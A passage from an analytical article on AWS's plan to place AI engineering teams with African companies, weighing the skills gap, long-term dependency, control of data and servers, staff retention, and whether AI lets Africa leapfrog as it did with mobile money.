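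AWS's descriptions of that pool differ. Tanuja Randery, who runs AWS in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told the summit that "we have the infrastructure and the skills", Gibson reported. In an article three months earlier, AWS had called South Africa's digital skills gap "our greatest challenge" as well as an opportunity, according to Engineering News' *Building South Africa's digital future* (2026). The article is more convincing, because AWS wouldn't need to send engineers to customers who could easily hire their own.

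AWS says it has trained over a million Africans in cloud and AI skills, including more than 350,000 South Africans in cloud skills since 2017. These totals include free courses, and someone who took one may be far from ready to run an insurer's AI claims agent.

### Would a pod make African companies more independent?

AWS's main argument for the unit in Africa, Malinga reported, is that its handover lets customers put AI into production without depending on outside specialists long term. This would be more valuable in a country where such specialists are scarce and a company may have to fly them in.

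Goldstuck, who writes for the South African technology site Gadget, notes that the handover is meant to keep expertise from leaving with the engineers, but he also sees the unit as a way for AWS to earn cloud revenue. Both points are correct, since a Kenyan insurer that could repair its own agent would still have to pay AWS in dollars every month.

Some critics worry more about who controls the servers. An article from MIT Sloan warns that when a country's banking or identity systems run outside its borders, someone outside the country can switch them off. Using the Cape Town region keeps the servers in Africa, but an American company still owns them. A local provider such as Cassava would reduce this risk only partly. According to idosum, Cassava depends mainly on Western capital, and its shareholders include Google and Nvidia.

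idosum considers refusing foreign AI worse than using it well, and sees a bigger danger in companies gradually losing control of valuable data through careless agreements. African banks and telecom companies hold records of mobile payments and informal lending that hardly exist elsewhere, and a pod's knowledge graph would document what those records mean. A lender should therefore decide in its contract what AWS may reuse, before the engineers ask its loan officers how they judge borrowers.

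A customer can also lose the transferred skills if the people it trained leave. An engineer who has just spent 45 days building agents with AWS would be an attractive recruit for other companies and for AWS itself. The customer could train at least three people instead of one and ask AWS not to hire them for a year or two. Both measures would cost little compared with the engagement.

### The leapfrog argument

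Ball compared AWS's African plans to the continent's adoption of mobile phones and mobile money, which didn't wait for copper telephone lines or bank branches. She expects AI to let new companies overtake established ones in the same way. Whitehead (2026), in *AWS Commits $1.5bn to Africa Through 2029 and Makes the Leapfrog Case*, objects in the headline that "the analogy has a gap".

The World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, also expressed doubt about leapfrogging, saying he was "not certain" and that large AI systems need a lot of computing power and electricity, according to GovInsider's *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI*. The bank's *World Development Report 2026* warns that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries because it needs computing power, electricity, data and skills. Ball herself cited an estimate that AI could add four percentage points to Africa's GDP, but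 only if the right foundations are in place.

Mobile networks also needed masts and electricity, so AI's need for infrastructure doesn't rule out a similar leap. A Nairobi start-up can rent a model that runs in another country, which is much easier than building a data center. But it would still have to get its agent from pilot to production, and that is harder than renting the model.

Ball's argument is strongest for young companies. An insurer that opened three years ago, with all its policies in one modern database, could well put an agent into production sooner than a rival with a 20-year-old system. The East African insurer that took 20 days may be an example, though Ball didn't give its age. Such a company would also need a pod least. The older insurer would benefit more from one, but would still have to connect its old systems.
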